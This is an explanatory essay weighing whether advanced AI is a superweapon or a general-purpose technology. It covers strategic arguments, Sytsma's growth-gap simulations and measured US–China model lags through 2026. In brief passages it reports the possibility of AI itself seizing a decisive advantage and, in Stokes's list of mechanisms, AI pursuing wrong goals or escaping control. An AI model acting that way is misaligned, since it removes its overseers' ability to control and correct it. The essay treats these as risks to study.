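# Is advanced AI a superweapon or a general-purpose technology? What the evidence through 2026 shows

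## The two pictures of advanced AI and what each predicts

People disagree about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will change the balance of power between states. Some strategists expect it to be a superweapon, giving the first country to build a sufficiently capable system a lead that its rivals cannot counter. Others expect it to be a general-purpose technology like steam power, electricity and the computer, which spread to every industrial country and did most for those that used them best. The dispute matters most for the United States and China, and it affects which strategy a country should choose. If AI is a superweapon, there is a strong case for a denial strategy, which means keeping rivals away from advanced AI and from compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run it. A diffusion strategy, in which a country spreads its own AI widely at home and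 abroad, makes more sense if AI is closer to electricity.

In a superweapon world, the leader in advanced AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage before rivals catch up. In a general-purpose technology world, AI spreads across many users and uses, and each country's power depends on how well it adopts the technology. These definitions don't depend on how capable AI becomes. Either world could have strong AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that does virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they do and faster and cheaper.

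### The superweapon picture

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In a contest between states, it means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Bostrom also worried that the AI itself might gain the advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats that fear separately, as the "extinction doctrine". The superweapon picture is what the paper calls the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) will keep control of it and use it to prevail over everyone else.

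Amadori and colleagues break the doctrine into three steps. First, AI systems take over the work of designing and improving AI (AI-automated research), so a company's progress then depends on how good its existing AI is at research. Whoever has the best AI improves fastest, so even a small lead grows. Second, the leader applies its AI to military technology: cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, defences against weapons of mass destruction, and automated industries that produce all of this in quantity. Third, the leader uses or threatens to use these weapons to stop every other AI programme, which makes its lead permanent. The conclusion needs all three steps, because a growing lead that never produces usable force is only a commercial success.

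Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for the superweapon view in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his count, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He then supposed that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the historical rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same lead the coalition had over Iraq.

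His stronger claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", assumes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI-automated research takes systems from roughly human level to well beyond it within months. In that case, Aschenbrenner thought, the leader might not need to build much, because superhuman hacking could shut down an adversary's forces before anyone had deployed the new AI widely. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He also thought China could gain this advantage instead of the United States, by making good enough chips, building more electric power and stealing the algorithms, so he wanted American laboratories to lock down their secrets.

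The argument that a lead of months could be worth decades of progress predates Aschenbrenner's essay and does not require a sudden intelligence explosion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the premise that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. That premise comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom opponents of the superweapon picture often cite. Kokotajlo judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At sea, a single ship of a new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old type. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough.

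Kokotajlo argued that a project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, as long as it used everyone's public advances and kept its own secret. Leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because people would still do them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. He put the chance that a single project would be in a position to take a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, and he called his case an argument by analogy. He acknowledged that the analogy has a weakness, since nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution and England failed to keep its machinery at home. He answered that whole economies leak more than AI projects do. That answer is weaker for a company that sells access to its best model, because a rival can copy the model's abilities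 by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation.

Superiority also comes in degrees. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, distinguished between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance outmatches its rivals in every kind of force except nuclear weapons, but their nuclear deterrents still protect them. A strategic monopoly removes that protection, and the state could, in words that Amadori and colleagues quote, "reshape world affairs on its own terms". Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage as defined above. Subnuclear dominance would still be enormously valuable, and a government might well race for it.

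*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that belief in a permanent winner underlies much of the talk about national security and AI, as well as the valuations of AI companies and the original case for investing in them.

### The general-purpose technology picture

Economists call a technology general-purpose (a GPT, unrelated to the chatbot) when it finds uses across the whole economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued, most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that national power depends much more on the diffusion of such a technology than on inventing it first. By diffusion he means its spread into everyday use by firms, governments and people. He draws on three industrial revolutions. According to UBS's summary of the book, Britain's early lead in steam power eventually gave way to American and German dominance. In an interview with Schneider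 and Hauser (2023), *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said that diffusion leads to power because it drives long-term productivity growth, and a country can turn economic power into other kinds more easily than the reverse.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but his descendants do not rule the world, and all developed countries now have electricity. Alexander was illustrating what would follow if AI were "only" a normal transformative technology. He does not think it is, and he later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress to superintelligence. So people on both sides can agree on what a world with AI as a general-purpose technology would look like, and still disagree about whether we live in that world.

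Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this picture its fullest application to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). In slides of the same name, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model. Companies build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Early users experiment with the products, and then organisations and institutions adapt. Every stage has speed limits, and a breakthrough in the laboratory does not by itself change laws or retrain workers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the core of the thesis, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect this "normal" technology to have profound effects, and they compare it to electricity.

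Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) also respond to the superweapon picture in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an explosion, and the bomb immediately changed the war and world politics. They argue that AGI will have neither property, because no particular capability threshold matters and its effects will come only as it diffuses. They also don't expect a lasting lead, because hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills and most work in private companies, so nobody can keep secrets on that scale. In 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in models, a gap that matters little if the diffusion that settles the outcome takes decades. They thought the real American advantage was in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training.

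In the debate over AI-automated research, Alexander thinks the conclusion depends on whether AI can improve itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not. They doubt that self-improving AI is close, and they hold that an AI which improved its own design would still be limited by the need for real-world data, by costs, and by the institutions that have to let it act. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they concede that they could be wrong about unbounded self-improvement and ask for early-warning systems to detect it.

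The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six theses, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The historical argument does have a gap. With steam and electricity, people had to redesign the factories and learn the new trades. If AI could do much of that work itself, the old timetables would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread, at least where no law or physical process slowed it down.

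### Positions between the ends

Several writers hold views between these two pictures. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon accepts that AGI could give a state massive economic and conventional military advantages, but holds that the state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. His view allows for dominance below the nuclear level but not for the monopoly.

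The China analyst Dan Wang is closer to the general-purpose technology view. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes him as sceptical of the decisive advantage but not of AI itself. Wang thinks Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no obvious way for the United States to keep superintelligence to itself, just as it could not keep the bomb to itself. Roggeveen adds that coming first with the bomb mattered in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second, third or fourth mattered in the Cold War.

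Much of this depends on how fast AI capabilities change. Christiano already made this point in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

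AI could also be weapon-like in one field and ordinary in others. Hacking is the obvious candidate for a weapon-like field, because the targets are already online, software can be copied instantly, and the attacker does not have to wait for the victim to reorganise a business around the new tool. A hospital or shipyard would have to reorganise its work to make full use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an inconsistent hodgepodge, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. This is a good objection to averaging the two views, for instance by expecting AI to spread at an intermediate speed without giving a reason. It is a weaker objection to treating each field separately, if the bottlenecks differ between fields.

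### Predictions by field

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The frontier lead is how far the best model is ahead of a follower's best, in months or in measured capability. Commoditization happens when rival products become nearly interchangeable and compete on price. It goes faster when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough compute can run them.

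| Field | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier leads | The lead holds or widens once AI does the research, and each month of it is worth more | Followers keep closing the gap, because knowledge and people move between companies and countries |
| Commoditization | The most capable models stay scarce, and owners may withhold them; cheap substitutes lack the abilities that matter | Many suppliers, some of them open-weight, sell models of similar quality at falling prices |
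| AI-automated research | Progress speeds up sharply, and most for whoever is already ahead | Progress speeds up within limits of compute, data and experiment, and followers get the benefit too |
| Hacking | The leader can cripple a rival's forces and infrastructure faster than defenders can repair them | Attackers and defenders get similar tools, and the outcome depends on who applies them more thoroughly |
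| Military effect | A short lead produces one-sided victories and in the end threatens nuclear deterrents | Gains come through training, procurement and organisation; rivals copy them and deterrence holds |
| Economic diffusion | Automated research and robot factories lift the leader's growth to tens of percent a year, possibly after the contest is over | Productivity rises over decades, and most where skills and digital systems are already in place |
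| Conduct of states | Secrecy, state control of laboratories, espionage, threats of sabotage | Export promotion, training, common standards, subsidies for adoption |

The general-purpose entries on hacking and military effect are less firm than others because they are mostly inferences from the argument about diffusion, and defenders of that argument might word them differently. Aschenbrenner wrote directly about leads, research, hacking, weapons and growth, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote directly about leads, research and diffusion.

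The conduct row is the hardest to interpret. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes American policy as suited to an arms race, secretive and built on denying China access to technology. It argues that the contest looks more like a race between platforms and innovators, with several winners and adoption as the main measure. If that is right, a government can act as though AI were a superweapon even when it is a general-purpose technology. Karl Mueller makes the general point in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can really do.

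### How much one observation should count

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if one picture of advanced AI is right than if the other is. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first picture divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the first picture over the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

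Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the superweapon world, a probability of 20%. They then observe something that had a probability of 0.6 in a superweapon world and 0.3 in a general-purpose technology world. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. The general-purpose technology world is still more likely, even though the observation favors the superweapon world.

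Not seeing the thing is also evidence. Its absence had a probability of 0.4 in the superweapon world and 0.7 in the general-purpose technology world, so the odds of the superweapon world are multiplied by 4/7 and fall from 1:4 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%. The percentages assume that one of the two worlds is the true one. Anyone who gives weight to the middle positions can still use the odds to compare the two ends, but has to set some probability aside for those positions.

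News that seems to favour one picture often fits the other too. Aschenbrenner would expect a new model to break records, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising, and they have written that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Slow adoption by business fits their picture well, but it also fits the version of Aschenbrenner's in which hacking decides the outcome before anyone deploys the new AI widely.

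Several indicators together can shift the odds a lot if each adds new information. Two observations with a ratio of 2 would move the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, and a third would move them to 2:1. But a single new model might produce a record test score, a jump in AI-written code and a wave of alarmed speeches. Multiplying three ratios as though these were independent would count much of the same evidence three times.

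## What formal models say about when a lead lasts

If advanced AI is a superweapon, the leader keeps or widens its lead, but if it is a general-purpose technology, rivals catch up. Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how strong the forces that widen a lead must be to outweigh those that close it.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, models competition between a leader and a follower. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when it is self-reinforcing, so that the gaps in productivity and income keep widening and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. Whether a lead qualifies therefore depends on whether it keeps growing, however large or small it is at the start.

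### The condition for a growing lead

Sytsma tracks three gaps. The technology gap is the difference in how good the two sides' AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. These three gaps and the amount of capital each side has determine the income gap.

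The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, and after that only feedback matters. When there is hardware to spare, two equations describe what happens:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

β measures learning by doing, meaning how much the wider use of AI improves the AI itself. ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. λx and λz describe what each gap does when left alone. A negative value is a decay rate: at −0.2, a gap halves in about three and a half years as the follower imitates the leader. A positive λx means that research reinforces itself, because better AI speeds up the leader's work on the next generation.

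If both gaps decay when left alone, the lead grows when

β × ρ > λx × λz

and fades when the left side is smaller. In words, the product of the two cross-feedbacks has to exceed the product of the two decay rates.

If both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2, the right side is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, and grows if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09. If the two gaps start out equal, each gap in the first case loses 0.2 of its size a year and gains 0.1 from the other, so it halves in about seven years. In the second case it gains 0.3, so it doubles in about seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio it measures. A leader whose AI started out 1.5 times as good as its rival's would therefore have AI 2.25 times as good after seven years and about 5 times as good after fourteen.

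The second case does not require AI to do research on AI, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. If research does reinforce itself, the condition is always met, because λx is positive and λz is negative. The right side is then below zero, and any lead grows, however weak the other feedbacks are.

The flywheel needs spare hardware, and a leader that deploys AI quickly tends to run out of it. Hardware then caps how much AI each side can run, and another loop takes over. Higher income pays for more data centres, these allow wider use, and wider use improves the AI and raises income again. With investment that responds quickly, the lead now grows if

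β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

where μ measures how strongly an income gap feeds investment in hardware, and λh is the decay rate of the hardware gap. Keep the decay rates at 0.2 and β at 0.3, the value that made the lead grow when hardware was plentiful. With μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead fades. It would take a μ above 0.08 to make it grow. Sytsma's range for μ starts at 0.003, roughly the share of world output that went into cloud infrastructure in 2025, and ends at 0.1, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation that puts 10% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure. A hardware shortage therefore makes it harder for a lead to grow, but a leader willing to reinvest on that scale can turn the shortage into a barrier against the follower.

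### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and how quickly capital flows to the more productive economy. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 simulated years.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
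|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead faded in about 20 to 24% of runs, almost regardless of the length of the head start. The length did affect how large the income gap became in the other runs. Between 39 and 62% of all runs reached a 100-fold gap, which from a level start requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. In the runs in the middle column, the lead formally counted as growing, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

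Self-reinforcing research was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, or 96%. The hardware loop drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove 2. Most runs that started with the flywheel hit a hardware limit before the gap got that large.

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. So in about five runs out of eight he assumed that research reinforces itself, which in this model is enough to make the lead grow. The table is therefore not a forecast that a decisive economic advantage is more likely than not.

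The results are more useful when the runs are split by whether λx was positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those reached the 100-fold gap, nearly four in five. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 reached it, about one in eighteen. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 20% chance and accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges would expect the extreme gap in about 20% of cases, compared with 51% across his simulations. The result depends mostly on whether AI-automated research speeds up the leader more than everyone else, an empirical question on which AI companies' research records bear directly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models part of this question formally, and its answer depends on how well extra AI researchers can substitute for extra compute.

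The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma started from recent software progress, which he put at 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, or a doubling every six months. Following estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, he assumed that automating research would make this progress four times as fast, adding three times the original speed. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which he rounded down. But this is the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away from a follower without it. In the model, λx is a speed per unit of existing gap, so the leader's speed advantage grows as the gap widens. The two are equal only when the gap is 1 in natural logarithms, meaning the leader's technology is about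 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Sytsma also held every parameter constant for 20 years. At a λx of 0.50, a 10% lead in technology would become a lead of more than a million to one within ten years, even without the other feedbacks. This result is not a literal forecast. Sytsma describes the equations as a first approximation and notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would usually become very large but finite instead of widening endlessly.

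He had no data for β and ρ, and drew both uniformly from 0 to 1. About five out of six draws have a product above 0.04, so decay rates of 0.2 would seldom hold back a lead if hardware were plentiful. The simulations establish that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still stop the leader after falling well behind. He took the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income was first five times the follower's, changed some parameters and reran the rest of the 20 years.

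He tested two packages of measures. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and building infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the other side's AI out of third countries. The strongest version of denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 11.5% of cases with self-reinforcing research and 92.8% of cases without it. Containment prevented the gap in only 0.8% and 19.3% of cases, respectively. When the strongest version of denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing research and 6.9 years without it.

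Strong denial at an early stage prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps that involved self-reinforcing research, but that share fell quickly as the follower waited. Sytsma concludes that timing can matter more than force, and that a follower who waits for proof may act too late.

The 11.5% figure partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the measures. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the self-reinforcing runs have values of up to 0.50. In any run that starts above 0.06, research still reinforces itself after denial, and the lead keeps growing. A measure that stopped the leader's AI from speeding up its research would do better, but Sytsma did not identify one. The 92.8% figure is uncertain because it rests on little more than 80 runs.

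In Sytsma's simulation, the follower applies the package to the leader. If the United States is ahead, Sytsma tested what China could do to slow it down. The package resembles American export controls on China, but the results are weak evidence of what those controls would do to China.

A leader's denial strategy might work by lowering the decay rates in these equations, because it makes the leader's technology harder to copy and its chips harder to buy. Suppose both decay rates are 0.2 and both cross-feedbacks are 0.15. The lead fades because the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.0225) is smaller than the product of the decay rates (0.04). If controls halved both decay rates, their product would fall to 0.01 and the lead would grow. If research already reinforces itself, the lead grows even without controls, and they only make it grow faster. Sytsma did not simulate any of this, and the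 example leaves out the possibility that controls push the follower to invest more in its own chips.

### From income to power

A 100-fold income gap would have no precedent in great-power rivalry. Sytsma calculates that a leader putting 10% of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output. But he distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from coercive dominance, and he leaves open whether it would lead to military or political control.

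Davidson goes further in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that economic growth alone might give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, without aggression against anyone. He sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop it, which matters a great deal when the rival has nuclear weapons and can see what is coming. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to the 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing research took only three years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states facing subjugation would consider sabotage and even military strikes, and could also steal the leader's model weights. Sytsma's equations include neither these responses nor alliances.

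Sytsma's model addresses the first step of the superweapon argument, the growing lead, but covers little of the later steps from a growing lead to usable force. He also makes assumptions that favour rapid economic change: AI can fully substitute for human labour, and it works reliably under its owners' control. Full substitution removes many of the human bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the full-substitution assumption and finds that the lead can still grow. But while people remain important to production, each extra unit of AI adds less to output, which weakens the feedbacks that run through deployment.

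Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, starts from power and works back to the technology. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could add to or subtract from American and Chinese power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
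- AI that pursues the wrong goals or escapes control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Sytsma's model covers only the first of these, and he assumes the fourth away. A country could therefore be far ahead on his measure and still lose power, for instance because its own systems failed or its politics broke down under the strain. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. His framework is informed speculation, with no numerical estimates of which mechanism would matter most. It is still a better guide than an income ratio to what a government would have to check before concluding that a lead had become decisive.

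### Quantities to watch

Sytsma recommends tracking how strong the feedbacks are: how fast deployment is growing, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much deployment experience improves the models. He thinks these matter more than whether a model has passed a capability milestone. Stokes wants the US government to track both the inputs to AGI and performance thresholds for frontier models. The two approaches overlap on AI-automated research, where a threshold could mark when λx turns positive. For most other thresholds, Sytsma has the better case, since one can't tell from a test score alone whether followers are about to match it.

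His equations also imply that a lead can grow even when the capability gap between the best models is small. In the shorter article he cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the best American models in January 2025. Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without narrowing the gaps in deployment and hardware.

Even the capability gap is easy to mismeasure. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used a simpler leader–follower model to study how long a pause in AI development could hold. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, here meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. At constant speeds the gap settles at

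(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ diffusion rate

and then stays there. A leader with a lasting advantage in speed can thus keep a stable lead that neither fades nor feeds itself.

Suppose the leader gains 5 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 40 points, which the leader takes eight months to gain, so the follower is eight months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need about 16 months to catch up, because there would be less to copy as the gap closed. Gan distinguishes between the capability gap, the lag in calendar time and the catch-up time.

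In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project. From them, Gan calculates that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, so a follower can look close behind and still depend heavily on the leader. The example is an illustration, not an estimate for China or any other country, but it gives a reason to also track how fast a follower could advance with nobody to copy.

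The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In the example with a 40-point gap, suppose that better AI doubles the speed of research on both sides, to 10 points a month for the leader and 2 for the follower, while the diffusion rate stays at 10%. The gap then settles at 80 points, which is still a lag of eight months at the leader's new speed.

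## Measured gaps between the leading models and their followers

Since 2023, researchers have measured how long other companies take to match the world's best AI model. For Chinese models released in 2026, their estimates range from about two months to about eight. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests, and the same model can be about two months behind on one set of tests and about eight months behind on another.

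### How researchers measure a lead

The simplest method compares two models on one test, but a single test can miss a large gap. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. Both models solved 96% of a set of problems from a high-school mathematics competition. On PortBench, a private test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

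A combined index depends less on any one test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes similar indexes.

CAISI combines its tests in the way that examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers the question correctly is

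1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results together, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 7% chance.

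Any of these scores can be converted into a time lag by finding when the leader first reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

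A follower's lag therefore grows by a day every day until its next release. If a company releases a model every three months, and each one matches the frontier of two months earlier, the company is between two and five months behind, and three and a half on average. Headlines at each launch, however, report a gap of two months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The tests in DeepSeek's own report on V4 put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, puts the gap at 2.2 months.

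Some tests are too easy to show which model leads. RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, counts GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, among those that nearly every model now solves. Such tests help show how open models caught up, but they no longer separate one model from another. The three mathematics tests among the nine in CAISI's comparison have much the same problem, since all four models scored between 90 and 100% on them.

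Developers can also train for a public test, whether deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai placed its new GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

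But outsiders cannot check private tests, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors. It did commit to its set of tests before seeing the DeepSeek results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's published scores. *How far behind are open models?* also found a difference between public and private tests, so CAISI's choice of tests probably isn't the only cause. Set-up can still affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

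Distillation can likewise bring a follower close on some tests and leave it far behind on others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results for small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1, and 34% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 72% for R1.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks this practice, called distillation, could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not the tenfold needed to make up for the larger budgets of the leading American companies. The rest of the catching up has to come from published or leaked ideas and the followers' own research.

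### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The table shows how far notable open-weight models lagged behind the leading models on the day of release. All except those from Meta and Amazon are Chinese. The Artificial Analysis figures for DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from yaroslavvb, and the others come from Raschka. The two sources used different Artificial Analysis indexes, so small differences between rows mean little.

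| Model | Weights published | Lag on Artificial Analysis's indexes | Lag on CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 2.3 months | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 3.1 months | – |
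| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 2.1 months | – |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 5.7 months | – |

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 followed 130 days later. That lag of a little over four months was much shorter than the nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3, which came out only weeks before R1. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones.

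The announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 made many people think the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding ranking, and that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. However, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied Moonshot's own test results and found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. A week after the announcement, British and American government testers found it well behind the best American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason.

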